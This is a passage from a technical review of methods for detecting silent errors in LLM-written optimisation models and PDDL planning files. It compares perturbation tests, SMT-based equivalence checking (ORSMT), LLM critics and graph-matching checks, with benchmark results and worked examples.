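ReLoop first prompts the LLM to work in four stages: understand the problem, write the mathematics, write the code, and check the code against the description. It then runs the program and returns any error for up to three rewrites. If the formulation is infeasible, the error message includes a minimal set of constraints that contradict one another. None of this is likely to expose a silent failure, so ReLoop adds a perturbation test:

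1. An LLM reads the description and lists up to ten constraints and ten cost or revenue terms that the program should contain, with the parameter behind each.
2. ReLoop changes one parameter drastically. It cuts a capacity or a cost to a thousandth of its value, or multiplies a demand by 100.
3. The solver runs again, and ReLoop calculates how far the objective has moved as a share of its original value.
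4. If the objective moved by less than 5%, ReLoop treats the component as probably missing and asks for a repair. It takes no action between 5% and 30%. A larger change, or an infeasible result after changing a constraint, counts as evidence that the component is present.

In the two-depot example, the firm ships 70 units and the optimal cost is 220. If each capacity is a separate parameter, the test gives these results:

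| Program | Capacity changed | New result | ReLoop's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's capacity missing | B, from 80 to 0.08 | 220 | Missing |
| Faithful | B, from 80 to 0.08 | Infeasible | Present |
| Faithful | A, from 60 to 0.06 | 220 | Missing |
| B's capacity entered as 800 | B, from 800 to 0.8 | Infeasible | Present |

The first two verdicts are right. The third is a false alarm, because A's limit is in the program but the cheapest plan doesn't use A. Cutting A's opening cost or unit cost to a thousandth also leaves the optimum at 220, so the test would raise three false alarms about this depot. The test passes the last row because the program has a capacity limit for B, although that limit is ten times too high.

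To limit the damage from false alarms, ReLoop undoes any repair that changes the objective by more than 4%. As Lian and colleagues describe it, this rule also undoes correct repairs. With 90 units to ship, the program that omits B's capacity limit gives a cost of 240. Adding the limit raises the cost by 50%, to the correct 360, so ReLoop would restore the faulty program.

### Which part of ReLoop helped

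Lian and colleagues added the steps one at a time, and also ran them on MAMO-ComplexLP, a set of 203 shorter problems whose constraints interact less. The table gives the share of programs that ran with a feasible result and the share that were correct by the strict standard:

| Steps included | Claude, retail: ran | Claude, retail: correct | DeepSeek, retail: ran | DeepSeek, retail: correct | Claude, MAMO: correct | DeepSeek, MAMO: correct |
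|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 72.1% | 22.6% | 91.1% | 0.5% | 70.4% | 60.1% |
| Four-stage prompt | 93.7% | 31.1% | 53.2% | 3.7% | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| Plus execution repair | 99.5% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% | 75.4% | 60.6% |
| Plus perturbation test | 100.0% | 31.1% | 97.4% | 5.8% | 79.8% | 62.6% |

All of Claude's gain in strict accuracy on the retail problems came from the four-stage prompt. Execution repair got 84 more of DeepSeek's programs to run, but only four more were correct. The perturbation test added no strictly correct answers for either model.

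On MAMO-ComplexLP, the perturbation test raised Claude's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. It corrected 11 wrong answers but made two correct ones wrong, so the paper's statement that this step never degrades performance is true of average accuracy but not of every problem. The four-stage prompt can also lower accuracy. OptMATH-32B, a model already trained to write optimisation code in its own format, fell from 56.2% to 31.0% on the same benchmark under ReLoop.

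Lian and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to the kind of error. A program for a short problem may lack one constraint, which the test can find. The faulty retail programs mostly structure the whole problem differently, and every parameter still affects the objective. On a third benchmark, IndustryOR, 34% of the deviations from the reference were under 1% and 47% were over 10%. Lian and colleagues consider the large errors too fundamental to fix in three attempts. The 4% rule is another obstacle because it would undo any single repair that corrected an error that large.

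### Tests that a faithful formulation always passes

Lowering ReLoop's 5% threshold would not remove the false alarm about depot A, because the objective doesn't move at all. Li and Hai prove that no threshold solves this problem: a test of this kind either flags some faithful formulations or never flags anything. Their own tests use the direction in which the optimum moves, or a result that theory fixes exactly. For a minimisation problem, the main ones are:

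| Change to the data | Required result |
|---|---|
| Raise a capacity | The optimal cost does not rise |
| Raise a requirement or a unit cost | The optimal cost does not fall |
| Raise a requirement in equal steps, allowing fractions | Each step costs at least as much as the last |
| Set a capacity to zero, or a requirement to a huge number | The problem becomes infeasible, if the true problem would |
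| Make an activity extremely expensive | The optimum equals the one with that activity forbidden |
| Set all requirements to zero | The cost is zero, if there are no unavoidable costs |
| Swap all the numbers of two interchangeable items | The optimum stays the same |

The first test relies on the fact that raising a capacity can't raise the minimum cost. Suppose B's capacity rises from 80 to 90 units. Any plan that ships at most 80 units from B also ships at most 90, and no other constraint uses B's capacity, so every plan that was feasible before is still feasible at the same cost. That includes the old optimal plan, so the new optimum can't cost more. The argument holds with or without yes-or-no decisions, and whether or not the capacity limited the old plan. For example, raising A's capacity leaves the cost at 220, which the test correctly allows.

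The test can still expose a faulty program without a reference answer. Suppose an LLM swaps two numbers, writing the demand as 80 and depot B's capacity as 70. The program opens both depots, ships 70 units from B and 10 from A, and reports a cost of 350. The tester then raises B's stated capacity from 80 to 90. Because the program uses that number as the demand, it ships 10 more units from A and reports a cost of 380. In a faithful formulation, raising the capacity could not make the plan more expensive.

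### What these tests miss

The program that omits B's capacity is harder to detect with Li and Hai's tests than with ReLoop's. Setting B's capacity to zero should make the problem infeasible, because A can handle only 60 of the 70 units, but setting A's capacity to zero should leave it feasible. Li and Hai determine which result to expect by first solving a formulation they already trust. Benchmarks with annotated formulations provide one, but a user who had one would have little need for the LLM's. Without a trusted formulation, Li and Hai skip this test, and their remaining tests caught none of the 846 formulations from which they had deleted a constraint.

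A single number that is wrong by a constant factor is also hard to detect. The program treats B's capacity as a limit whether it uses 80 or 800, so it passes every test that changes only that number. Swapping the two depots' data can expose the error. With 90 units to ship, the program that multiplies B's capacity by ten reports a cost of 240. After the swap, B has A's old capacity of 60, which the program reads as 600, and the reported cost rises to 360. A correct program reports 360 both times. With 70 units to ship, however, the faulty program reports 220 before and after the swap, so the test misses the error.

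The tests also miss some differences that matter less. They don't detect when a program multiplies the whole objective by a positive constant, for example by working in cents, but this doesn't change which plan is best. They also miss an extra constraint that never limits the solution on the tested data, which is harmless only as long as it doesn't limit the solution on new data either.

Li and Hai took 326 correct formulations from NL4OPT, a benchmark of short word problems, and made 6,947 damaged copies with one change each. They ran their tests with and without access to the annotated formulation, and compared them with their own version of ReLoop's perturbation test. These are the shares that each method flagged:

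| Formulation | Li and Hai, with annotation | Li and Hai, without | ReLoop's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |
| One constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| One constraint missing | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| One objective term missing | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |

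ReLoop's test detected a larger share of most types of error, but it also flagged 54.9% of the correct formulations. It flagged 56.4% of the programs that optimise in the wrong direction, which is barely higher, so it is almost useless for detecting that error. Its detection rates for missing components are far enough above 54.9% to be useful, provided that someone can investigate the false alarms.

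Li and Hai measured the 54.9% using the detector without the repair step and its 4% rule, so it is not the share of correct programs that ReLoop would ruin. But acting on the warnings directly did lower accuracy on the benchmark MAMO EasyLP. A small LLM wrote eight programs per problem, and the most common answer was right for 43.6% of problems. When Li and Hai first discarded the programs that ReLoop's test flagged, accuracy fell to 29.8%.

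Li and Hai also tried a problem with three depots, similar to the two-depot example. The perturbation test gave four warnings about a program that encoded the problem correctly, the first about the capacity of the depot that the optimal plan leaves closed. Li and Hai's own tests gave no warnings about that program, but they also gave none after Li and Hai deleted the constraint that limits how much one depot can ship and stops it from shipping when closed.

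### False alarms outside the benchmark

A faithful formulation is guaranteed to pass only if each number's meaning is known. For new problems, Li and Hai use one LLM call to label every number in the text as a capacity, requirement, cost and so on, and a second to write the formulation using those labels. If the first call mislabels a number, a faithful formulation can fail.

Of 562 NL4OPT programs that returned the right value, the tests flagged 155. Li and Hai had an LLM review each flagged program, then checked some of its verdicts themselves, including every case it classified as a genuine violation. Five programs had the fault that the test reported, and another 31 had a different fault that happened not to change the answer. The other 119 were faithful to the problem and were flagged because of incorrect labels. A typical mistake was to label the hours needed per unit as a total requirement.

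Li and Hai then skipped tests wherever the label and the program disagreed about a number's role. This cut the flags on programs with the right value from 155 to 13, but the share of wrong programs caught fell from 27.6% to 15.9%.

Asking an LLM to judge the programs caught far more errors. DeepSeek-V4-flash identified 96.5% of the wrong programs but also rejected 35.6% of those with the right value. Unlike a failed test, its rejection doesn't give the user a specific data change to rerun. Li and Hai suggest acting on failed tests first and treating the LLM's other objections as advice, which is sensible as long as someone also checks the labels.

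### Errors in the reference values

The reference values in these comparisons come from the benchmarks, and some of them are wrong. Li and Hai compared NL4OPT's annotated formulations with its published answers on 207 test problems. In 18 of them (8.7%), solving the formulation gave a different value from the published answer, whether or not the variables had to be whole numbers. In one case, the formulation gives 1,200 and the published answer is 648. Four of the published answers are about −100,000, which looks like a placeholder for "no solution", although the formulations do have solutions.

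A program made this comparison and nobody reviewed the individual cases, so we don't know whether the formulation, the answer, or both are wrong in each. Li and Hai found another 38 suspicious answers across four benchmarks, where at least six of eight LLM-written programs passed the tests and agreed on a different value. They didn't confirm any of these as errors, and the programs could also agree because they encode the same misreading of the problem.

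An error rate of a few percent in the reference answers matters little when a model scores 0.5%, but it matters more for strong models. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score about 95%, and a model that scores higher must have matched some wrong answers.

### Asking about one concrete plan at a time

*VeriSimpl* uses the solver to construct questions that are easy enough for an LLM to answer reliably. For each constraint in a program, the solver looks for three concrete plans: one well within the limit, one exactly at it and one just beyond it. The LLM then judges from the original description whether each plan is allowed. In the paper's example, a timber company can store 200,000 units, but a faulty program divides this number by 10,000, so it allows a stock of 20 but not 21. An LLM can tell from the description that 21 is allowed,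 which exposes the error. The perturbation test could miss it, because the program does contain a storage limit.

Another set of questions checks the objective. After the solver finds the program's optimal plan, the method hides one value, such as the total profit, and asks the LLM to work it out from the rest. If the program charges storage costs several times for the same timber, the LLM's answer will differ from the solver's profit.

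*VeriSimpl* generates up to ten programs per problem and keeps the one that passes the most checks. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 65.5% with GPT-4o and 72.8% with DeepSeek's R1, compared with 59.1% and 67.9% when only the errors exposed by running the code were fixed. The paper doesn't compare the method with taking the most common answer from the ten programs, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

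Of the programs that passed every check, on average 91.5% were correct with GPT-4o and 78.5% with R1. But only about a third of GPT-4o's correct programs passed every check, and under a quarter of R1's did. On IndustryOR, roughly one in five of the programs that passed every check was wrong.

The paper describes two wrong programs that passed. One left out the cost of raw materials when calculating a pet-food company's profit. In one run, the LLM included those costs when it recalculated the profit, and the program failed. In another run, the LLM also left them out, and the program passed.

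The other case looks like a correct answer that the evaluation marked wrong. A bus service needs 60, 70, 60, 50, 20 and 30 staff in six consecutive four-hour periods, and each person works two periods in a row. The program's answer was 150 people, which is the correct minimum, though the program may have other faults. Everyone works in exactly one of the second, fourth and sixth periods, which together need 70 + 50 + 30 = 150 people. Starting 60, 10, 50, 0, 20 and 10 people in the six periods meets every requirement with that total. The paper says the answer is wrong because the program staffed each period independently, but that would take 290 people.

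### Training removes crashes faster than modelling errors

LLMs can also learn to use a solver's feedback while they write. In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write code, run it, read the output and revise, with up to eight turns per problem. It averaged 69.7% accuracy across eight benchmarks, compared with 36.3% for the untrained model with the same tools and number of turns.

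Training also changed how the model failed. Before training, 66.2% of failures were programs that crashed or gave no usable result. After training, only 14.3% were, and the largest group (53.4%) was programs that ran but returned the wrong objective value. The trained model failed on about 20% of all problems, so roughly 11% of its programs ran but returned a wrong value. Because there were far fewer failures in total after training, the larger share doesn't show that training created more of these silent failures.

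Training mostly taught the model to fix code that crashed, which accounted for 73.8% of the failures that training corrected. Wrong values accounted for 12.6%. When code crashes, the error message describes what went wrong, but a plausible wrong total gives no sign of an error.

Lu and colleagues' reward has a similar gap. During training, a program earned most of its reward if its objective value was within 0.001 of the reference value. They acknowledge that a matching objective value does not prove that the formulation is correct.

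## Right answers from wrong models: exact comparison with ORSMT

Like Lu and colleagues' reward, most benchmarks for solver code judge a program only by its optimal value. Comparing the text of two formulations would reject correct work, because people can write the same problem with different variable names, constraints in a different order or extra helper variables. Comparing plans is also unreliable, because a problem can have several optimal plans. As Wang, Zhu and colleagues explain in *ORGEval* (2025), benchmarks therefore solve the generated formulation and assume that a correct one will reproduce the reference value. According to *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025), the practice comes from mathematical word problems, where the LLM's answer is itself a number.

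The optimal value describes only the best plan. Suppose that in the original two-depot problem, with 70 units to ship, an LLM's code has a very large number in place of A's capacity of 60. The optimum is still 220, but the code also allows the firm to ship all 70 units from A, for 310. If B closes for repairs one week, the program will recommend that plan, when it should report that the problem has no feasible solution.

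Zhang and colleagues measured how often such faults escape a comparison of optimal values. They made 12,831 edited copies of reference formulations, with one change in each, and used exact methods to find out which edits altered the problem. Some did not, such as removing a constraint that the others already imply. These are the results for the 10,781 edits that did:

| Edit | Altered the problem | Missed by comparing optimal values |
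|---|---|---|
| Remove a constraint | 2,619 | 53.5% |
| Tighten a limit | 2,330 | 36.5% |
| Reverse an inequality | 2,420 | 13.2% |
| Allow fractions where the original needs whole numbers | 1,240 | 63.6% |
| Change a coefficient | 2,172 | 62.7% |
| All edits | 10,781 | 43.8% |

### Searching for a plan that only one version allows

The exact method is ORSMT, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026. It suits LLMs that write a formulation twice, first as mathematics and then as code. ORSMT reads the mathematics, runs the code, and captures the formulation that Gurobi receives after the code has filled in all the data. It then passes both versions to a logic solver.

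The logic solver handles what computer scientists call satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Given a set of arithmetic conditions, it looks for values that meet all of them. It either returns such values or proves that none exist, although on hard cases it may run out of time. Let $F_M$ be the set of decisions that the mathematics allows and $F_C$ the set that the code allows. ORSMT runs two searches over these sets:

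$$\text{find } x:\; x \in F_M,\; x \notin F_C \qquad\qquad \text{find } x:\; x \in F_C,\; x \notin F_M$$

The first looks for a decision that the mathematics allows and the code forbids, and the second for the reverse. In the depot example, the first search finds nothing, since any plan that respects A's limit of 60 also respects a looser one. The second can return this plan:

$$x_A = 70,\quad x_B = 0,\quad y_A = 1,\quad y_B = 0$$

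A plan with 70 units from A breaks the mathematical constraint $x_A \le 60y_A$ but satisfies every constraint in the code. The logic solver could also return a plan with 61 units from A and 9 from B. Any such plan proves that the versions differ, and the constraint it breaks shows where they differ. Both searches are necessary because, in the editing experiment, looking only for newly allowed decisions would have missed every tightened limit.

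Two versions can allow the same decisions and still disagree about which is best, so a third search looks for a pair of decisions that they rank differently:

$$\text{find } x, y \in F_M \cap F_C:\; (x \succ_M y \text{ and } y \succeq_C x) \;\text{ or }\; (x \succ_C y \text{ and } y \succeq_M x)$$

$x \succ_M y$ means that $x$ scores strictly better than $y$ under the mathematics, and $y \succeq_C x$ means that $y$ scores at least as well as $x$ under the code. Suppose the code leaves out the opening costs. Opening only B and shipping everything from it costs 220 under the mathematics, and opening A as well without using it costs 320. The code gives 70 for both plans, so the search reports a mismatch. Code that works in cents passes, because 22,000 is still less than 32,000. ORSMT checks separately whether the two versions assign the same values.

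If all three searches find nothing and both versions have a feasible plan, the versions provably match. The comparison still works when one version has extra helper variables, because ORSMT only checks whether some values for them would make the real decisions feasible.

In one IndustryOR problem, the task is to choose quantities of boats, planes, trains and trucks, given limited wood and steel. The LLM's mathematical formulation required at least as many planes as boats, but its code required at least as many boats as planes. Under both versions, the best plan is 89 trains and nothing else, and its value of 623 matches the reference value. ReLoop accepted the program with full confidence, but ORSMT found that a plan of one plane satisfies only the formulation, and a plan of one boat and one train satisfies only the code.

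### 4,931 right answers

Zhang and colleagues applied ORSMT to 3,034 problems from twelve benchmarks. Six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, each attempted every problem once, which gives 18,204 outputs. Each output should contain mathematics in a structured format and a Gurobi program, but many did not get that far:

| Result of the comparison | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Proven match | 7,867 |
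| Proven mismatch | 1,905 |
| Error in the program | 3,319 |
| Mathematics or program missing | 2,826 |
| Mathematics in an unsupported form | 1,092 |
| Search undecided | 904 |
| Other, such as variables that could not be paired | 291 |

Of the 18,204 outputs, 4,931 gave the reference value. In 4,588 of these (93%), the mathematics and code provably matched. The other 343 include proven mismatches, like the one about boats and planes, but also outputs with unusable mathematics and cases where the search was undecided. So at most 7% of the right answers came from code that provably did not match the LLM's own mathematics.

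That figure is reassuring only about the step from mathematics to code. The LLM may already have misread the problem when it wrote the mathematics. Of the 7,867 proven matches, 3,279, or about four in ten, did not give the reference value. In those cases, either the code faithfully implemented mathematics that led to a wrong answer, or the reference was wrong. Nobody has counted how many of the other 4,588 matches, which gave the right answer, also state the wrong problem.

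In 1,114 of the mismatches, the code allowed a decision that the mathematics ruled out. In 1,232, the code ruled out a decision that the mathematics allowed, and in 203, the two ranked decisions differently. Some pairs had more than one of these faults.

Larger models made far fewer of these mistakes. The mathematics and code did not match in 33.2% of outputs from the smallest model and 3.4% from the largest. Current models probably make them even less often, but that is only weak evidence of how often they misread a problem.

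ORSMT can also make the two versions agree by generating code from the mathematics or, if the mathematics is unusable, by exporting mathematics from the code. This step needs no LLM, and it doubled the number of matches to 15,724. But the translation produces a match even when the version it starts from is wrong, and in 1,717 of the new pairs neither version had a feasible plan. When Zhang and colleagues added revisions by an LLM and a rule to keep existing answers, the share of outputs with a match rose from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share with both a match and the reference value rose from 25.2% to 40.2%, so more than half of the matching pairs still did not give the reference value.

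The gain in right answers was much smaller for OptiMind, a system that had already solved 1,885 of the 3,034 problems. Adding ORSMT brought that to 1,904.

### Other detectors on the same pairs

Without an exact comparison, a user might ask an LLM to look for errors. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits this job into two checks. For the structure check, one LLM call summarises the problem text as a problem type, a variant and a list of constraints. A second call summarises the formulation alone in the same way, and a third compares the two summaries. For the solution check, one LLM describes the solver's answer in everyday words, and another looks for absurdities, such as more water leaving a reservoir than entering it. An LLM then revises the formulation to address objections from either check. With GPT-4o-mini, the full method raised accuracy, measured by optimal values,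 from 24% to 45% on IndustryOR.

Zhang and colleagues ran Opt-Verifier and ReLoop on the pairs that ORSMT had settled. They counted ReLoop's execution check separately from its perturbation test, which changes the data. The percentages cover the pairs on which each check reached a decision:

| Check | Mismatched pairs flagged | Matching pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ReLoop, execution | 181 of 1,897 (9.5%) | 29 of 7,859 (0.4%) |
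| ReLoop, changed data | 324 of 375 (86.4%) | 369 of at most 428 (at least 86%) |
| Opt-Verifier, structure | 1,656 of 1,905 (86.9%) | 4,576 of 7,867 (58.2%) |
| Opt-Verifier, solution | 1,633 of 1,741 (93.8%) | 7,001 of at most 7,867 (at least 89%) |

ReLoop's execution check rarely raised a warning, but most of its warnings were correct. ReLoop's test with changed data flagged matching and mismatched pairs at about the same rate, so its warnings were almost no help in telling them apart. Opt-Verifier's structure check caught most mismatches, but nearly three-quarters of its warnings were about pairs that matched.

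### Is 58.2% a false-alarm rate?

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other detectors were not built to compare mathematics with code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the checks "target different relations". Opt-Verifier compares a formulation with the problem text. If the mathematics and code share a misreading of that text, ORSMT proves that they match, but Opt-Verifier would be correct to flag the formulation. The structure check can also correctly pass a mismatched pair, since it checks the mathematics, which may be faithful even when the code is not.

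The published totals limit how far this can excuse the false alarms. Suppose the structure check was right to flag all 3,279 matching pairs with wrong answers. Then at least 4,576 − 3,279 = 1,297 of its warnings were for matching pairs with right answers, which is 28% of all such pairs. The same calculation for the solution check gives at least 3,722 warnings, or 81%. Some of those right answers may have come from wrong formulations, but it is implausible that four out of five pairs with right answers did.

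One of the solution check's false alarms came from bad arithmetic. The problem was to assign five construction companies to five stores as cheaply as possible, and the program found the optimum of 34. Opt-Verifier rejected this answer in favour of another assignment that it also priced at 34, but the costs it listed for that assignment add up to 37.

The original evaluation of Opt-Verifier reports much better results, but its precision figures don't show that Opt-Verifier can recognise a correct formulation. Liu and colleagues took 30 correct formulations of IndustryOR problems and made nine damaged copies of each. They report that precision for damaged formulations, the share of rejections that were deserved, was between 83% and 93%, depending on the check and the difficulty of the problems. Because nine out of ten formulations were damaged, a checker that rejected everything would have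 a precision of 90%.

Other LLM reviewers have had similar trouble. When Zhang and colleagues had an LLM compare each constraint with the problem text, it flagged 71% of the formulations with wrong answers and 43% of those with right ones. When asked for one overall judgment, it flagged only about 2% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones. The newer LLM in Li and Hai's experiment also rejected many programs with the right value. Opt-Verifier's actual false-alarm rate on the Qwen2.5 outputs is therefore probably below 58.2%, but too high for users to accept its objections without checking them.

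### EquivaMap, ORGEval and related checks

Other tests also compare a generated formulation with a reference formulation. In *EquivaMap* (2025), an LLM proposes how the variables of the two formulations correspond, and a program checks whether an optimal plan for one translates into an optimal plan for the other. This handles renamed variables, but it can pass the code without A's capacity, because the optimal plan doesn't use A. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) also has an LLM pair up the variables, but then runs almost the same searches as ORSMT. On 243 pairs in which one formulation lacked a constraint that didn't affect the optimum, SOVER was right about 241 and EquivaMap about 197. ORGEval turns each formulation into a graph, with a node for every variable and constraint, and tests whether the two graphs are identical apart from the order of the nodes. It would detect a changed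 capacity for either depot, since the number is part of the graph. But it would reject a program that splits $x_B \le 80y_B$ into $x_B \le 80$ and $x_B \le 1000y_B$, which together allow the same plans.

Zhang and colleagues tried simple versions of these tests on 562 pairs that provably differed and 787 that were provably equivalent. Comparing graphs caught every difference but also rejected 63% of the equivalent pairs. Comparing optimal plans caught 64% of the differences and rejected 23% of the equivalent pairs. The best models scored 54.8% on ORGEval's own benchmark, Bench4Opt, but given this strictness, some of the formulations it marked wrong may be correct.

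Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, used problems from Bench4Opt to test newer models. They report separately whether a formulation has the same feasible plans as the reference, the same ranking, the same optimal value and the same optimal plans, and they leave a verdict open when they can't prove it either way. Each model wrote 346 programs, with no chance to fix errors:

| Model | Programs that built a usable formulation | Ran, but provably differed from the reference | Graph test rejected, but feasible plans provably the same |
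|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 334 | 49 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 156 | 35 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 196 | 25 | 18 |

The middle column counts only differences that Zhu and Xu could prove, so the true numbers may be higher. The pairs in the last column may still have different objectives, so the graph test may have been right about some of them.

### Faults that survive a proven match

ORSMT compares the two versions for one set of numbers. The depot problem shows how much depends on those numbers:

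| Fault | Units to ship | Value from the code | Correct value | ORSMT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code lacks A's capacity | 70 | 220 | 220 | Mismatch |
| Code lacks B's capacity | 70 | 220 | 220 | Match |
| Code lacks B's capacity | 90 | 240 | 360 | Mismatch |
| Mathematics and code both lack the limit of 50 units from B | 70 | 220 | 360 | Match |

When the firm has 70 units to ship, no plan can take more than 70 from B, so the model allows the same plans with or without a limit of 80. ORSMT correctly proves that the two versions match. At 90 units, the limit rules out plans that take more than 80 from B, so a firm that reuses a program would have to repeat the comparison whenever the data change, or test the program on extreme data as Li and Hai do.

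The last row of the table describes a fault that ORSMT misses but a comparison with the reference value of 360 catches. Benchmarks include a reference value, but the firm doesn't have one.

The same thing happened with a MAMO problem about choosing tour packages at the lowest cost. The problem text set two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. The LLM's mathematical formulation included one of the capacity limits, its code included both, and neither included the quality requirements. The best plan under both versions was therefore to buy no tours, at a cost of zero. ORSMT detected the capacity limit missing from the formulation and restored it. The two versions then provably matched, but the cost was still zero. Only a comparison with the problem text recovered the quality requirements and the correct cost of 16,300.

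ORSMT also works only on linear formulations, in which the objective and each constraint add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and on a few structures that it can rewrite in that form. Large problems are harder for it to settle. Given ten seconds per problem, it settled all 1,508 problems with one to four constraints but only 4 of the 14 with 1,000 or more. Zhang and colleagues also tried larger formulations from FrontierOR, with over 20,000 constraints. The full searches settled 658 of the 1,383 questions about these formulations, but none about those with at least a million constraints.

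A proof also depends on ORSMT reading both versions correctly and on the logic solver having no bugs. To check for solver bugs, Zhang and colleagues encoded the same questions separately for two solvers, Z3 and cvc5. The two agreed on all 110,366 questions that both could settle.

ORSMT can check a formulation against the request itself if someone first turns the request into formal requirements. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 654 pairs of mathematics and code. They proved that 293 met all the requirements and that 54 broke a requirement stated in the problem. Another 75 broke only symmetry conditions, which reference formulations often add to rule out equivalent copies of the same plan. The remaining 232 were undecided. If a benchmark publishes a reference formulation, the requirements can come from that. Otherwise a person or an LLM has to extract them from the text, and may overlook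 the same sentence that the first LLM did.

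## Planning files that can be solved but misstate the task

ORSMT can prove that an LLM's mathematics and code match, but not that either represents what the user asked for. PDDL files can likewise be solvable but misstate the task. An LLM writes the files from a description, and a classical planner then searches for a plan. In most experiments, the LLM receives a correct domain file and writes only the problem file.

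Suppose blocks a, b and c are all on the table, and the user wants a tower with a on b and b on c. A faithful goal is:

```
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

The shortest plan takes four actions: pick up b, stack it on c, pick up a, stack it on b. If the LLM drops the condition `(on b c)`, the shortest plan has only two actions, picking up a and stacking it on b. The file parses, the planner solves it, and VAL confirms that the plan is valid. A planner that guarantees shortest plans will also prove that no shorter one exists. But b is not on c, and finishing the tower now takes six more actions, two more than at the start, because the robot has to take a off b and put it down before it can move b.

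A missing fact in the starting state is often easier to notice than a missing goal condition. Planners treat any fact missing from the starting state as false, so if the file omits the fact that c is clear, nothing can ever go on top of c, and the planner finds no plan. Dropping a goal condition can't cause this failure, because every plan for the full goal also reaches the weaker one.

### Planetarium's three-level score

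Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, introduced a score that separates these cases. A problem file is *parseable* if it follows the rules of PDDL, *solvable* if some plan also reaches its goal, and *equivalent* if it represents the same task as the reference file. These are the results for different versions of the three-block file:

| Version | Parseable | Solvable | Equivalent |
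|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goal also lists `(clear a)` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Goal lacks `(on b c)` | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start lacks `(clear c)` | Yes | No | No |
| Closing bracket missing | No | No | No |

Comparing the text of two files would wrongly reject the version that adds `(clear a)`, since nothing can be on top of a once all three blocks are in the tower. The equivalence check avoids this in three steps:

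1. **Complete the goal.** The program adds every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached. If a is on b and b is on c, then a is clear, c is on the table and the arm is empty.
2. **Turn each file into a graph.** Every object becomes a node, and so does every fact. The node for `(on a b)` has an edge to a, labelled as the first argument, and an edge to b, labelled as the second. The labels also record whether the fact belongs to the start or the goal.
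3. **Match the graphs.** The program looks for a way to pair the objects in one file with those in the other so that all the nodes and edges agree.

Completing the goal doesn't restore a dropped `(on b c)`, because `a` can be on `b` without `b` being on `c`. The two graphs then contain different facts, and no pairing of objects makes them match.

The same pairing normally has to work for both the start and the goal. But a request for "a tower of height 3" doesn't specify which blocks to use, so for such tasks the program compares the starts and the goals separately. Zuo and colleagues proved that the check agrees with their formal definition of equivalence if both files use the same domain. Completing the goal efficiently requires code written for each domain, which they supplied for three domains: Blocksworld, Gripper (a robot carries balls between rooms) and Floor Tile (robots paint a grid).

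Allowing different names can hide an error when the user has named the objects. In the example, all three blocks start on the table, so the program can pair a with c and c with a. A file with the goal of c on b and b on a then passes as equivalent to the reference, although its tower is upside down. An LLM may rarely make this mistake, but a check that kept the user's names fixed would catch it.

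### From 25% to nearly 100%

Planetarium pairs 145,918 descriptions with reference files. In the original tests, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. The highest equivalence rate was 34.2%, from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on Planetarium examples.

Models often declared types for the objects, such as "block" or "ball", in domains that don't use types. Some of these failures came from that rather than from misunderstanding the task, and accuracy rose considerably when the check ignored the type declarations.

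*An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (Vyas, Graux and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 13,203 of Planetarium's problems. The best, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote an equivalent file about 32% of the time. GPT-4o-mini had the highest share of parseable files but one of the lowest shares of equivalent ones, so how often a model's files parsed was a poor guide to how often they matched the task.

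*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey from August, still gives 24.8% to 34.2% as the range for Planetarium. Newer models do far better. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, a study from September, tested three models on 60 Planetarium problems, with up to two rounds of repair:

| Model | Planner found a plan | Equivalent | Equivalent, with one solved example in the prompt |
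|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0% | 26.7% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Repair explains little of the newer models' success. Without an example, GPT-5.5 scored 93.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 96.7% on the first attempt.

The problems in Rosa and colleagues' Blocksworld, Gripper and Floor Tile tests were probably easier than most of Planetarium's. They listed about 18 facts on average, while fewer than 3% of Planetarium's problems have 20 or fewer. But GPT-4.1-mini still did poorly on the same tests, so most of the difference in the table comes from the models.

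### Repairing files without a reference

A benchmark can compare a file with a reference, but a user has to judge it by other means. Rosa and colleagues built a pipeline for this situation. After an LLM writes a problem file, the pipeline checks that:

- the file parses;
- its objects and facts fit the domain file;
- a planner finds a plan, and VAL accepts it;
- a second LLM call, the *critic*, finds no mismatch with the description.

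If any check fails, the LLM receives the error messages and objections and revises the file, up to twice. Rosa and colleagues compared the results with the references only after this process ended. For most domains, they used a stricter comparison than Planetarium's. Their comparison allows different names but does not complete the goal, so it would reject the file that adds `(clear a)`.

They used three data sets. Besides Planetarium, they took problems from AutoPlanBench, which generates its descriptions from the reference files with templates. The third set has 60 problems in PDDL 2.1, the 2002 version of the language, which can express durations, quantities and a metric to optimise. These are GPT-4.1-mini's results without an example in the prompt:

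| Data set | Passed all checks, before → after repair | Planner found a plan, after repair | Matched the reference, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium | 33.3% → 50.0% | 65.0% | 18.3% → 26.7% |
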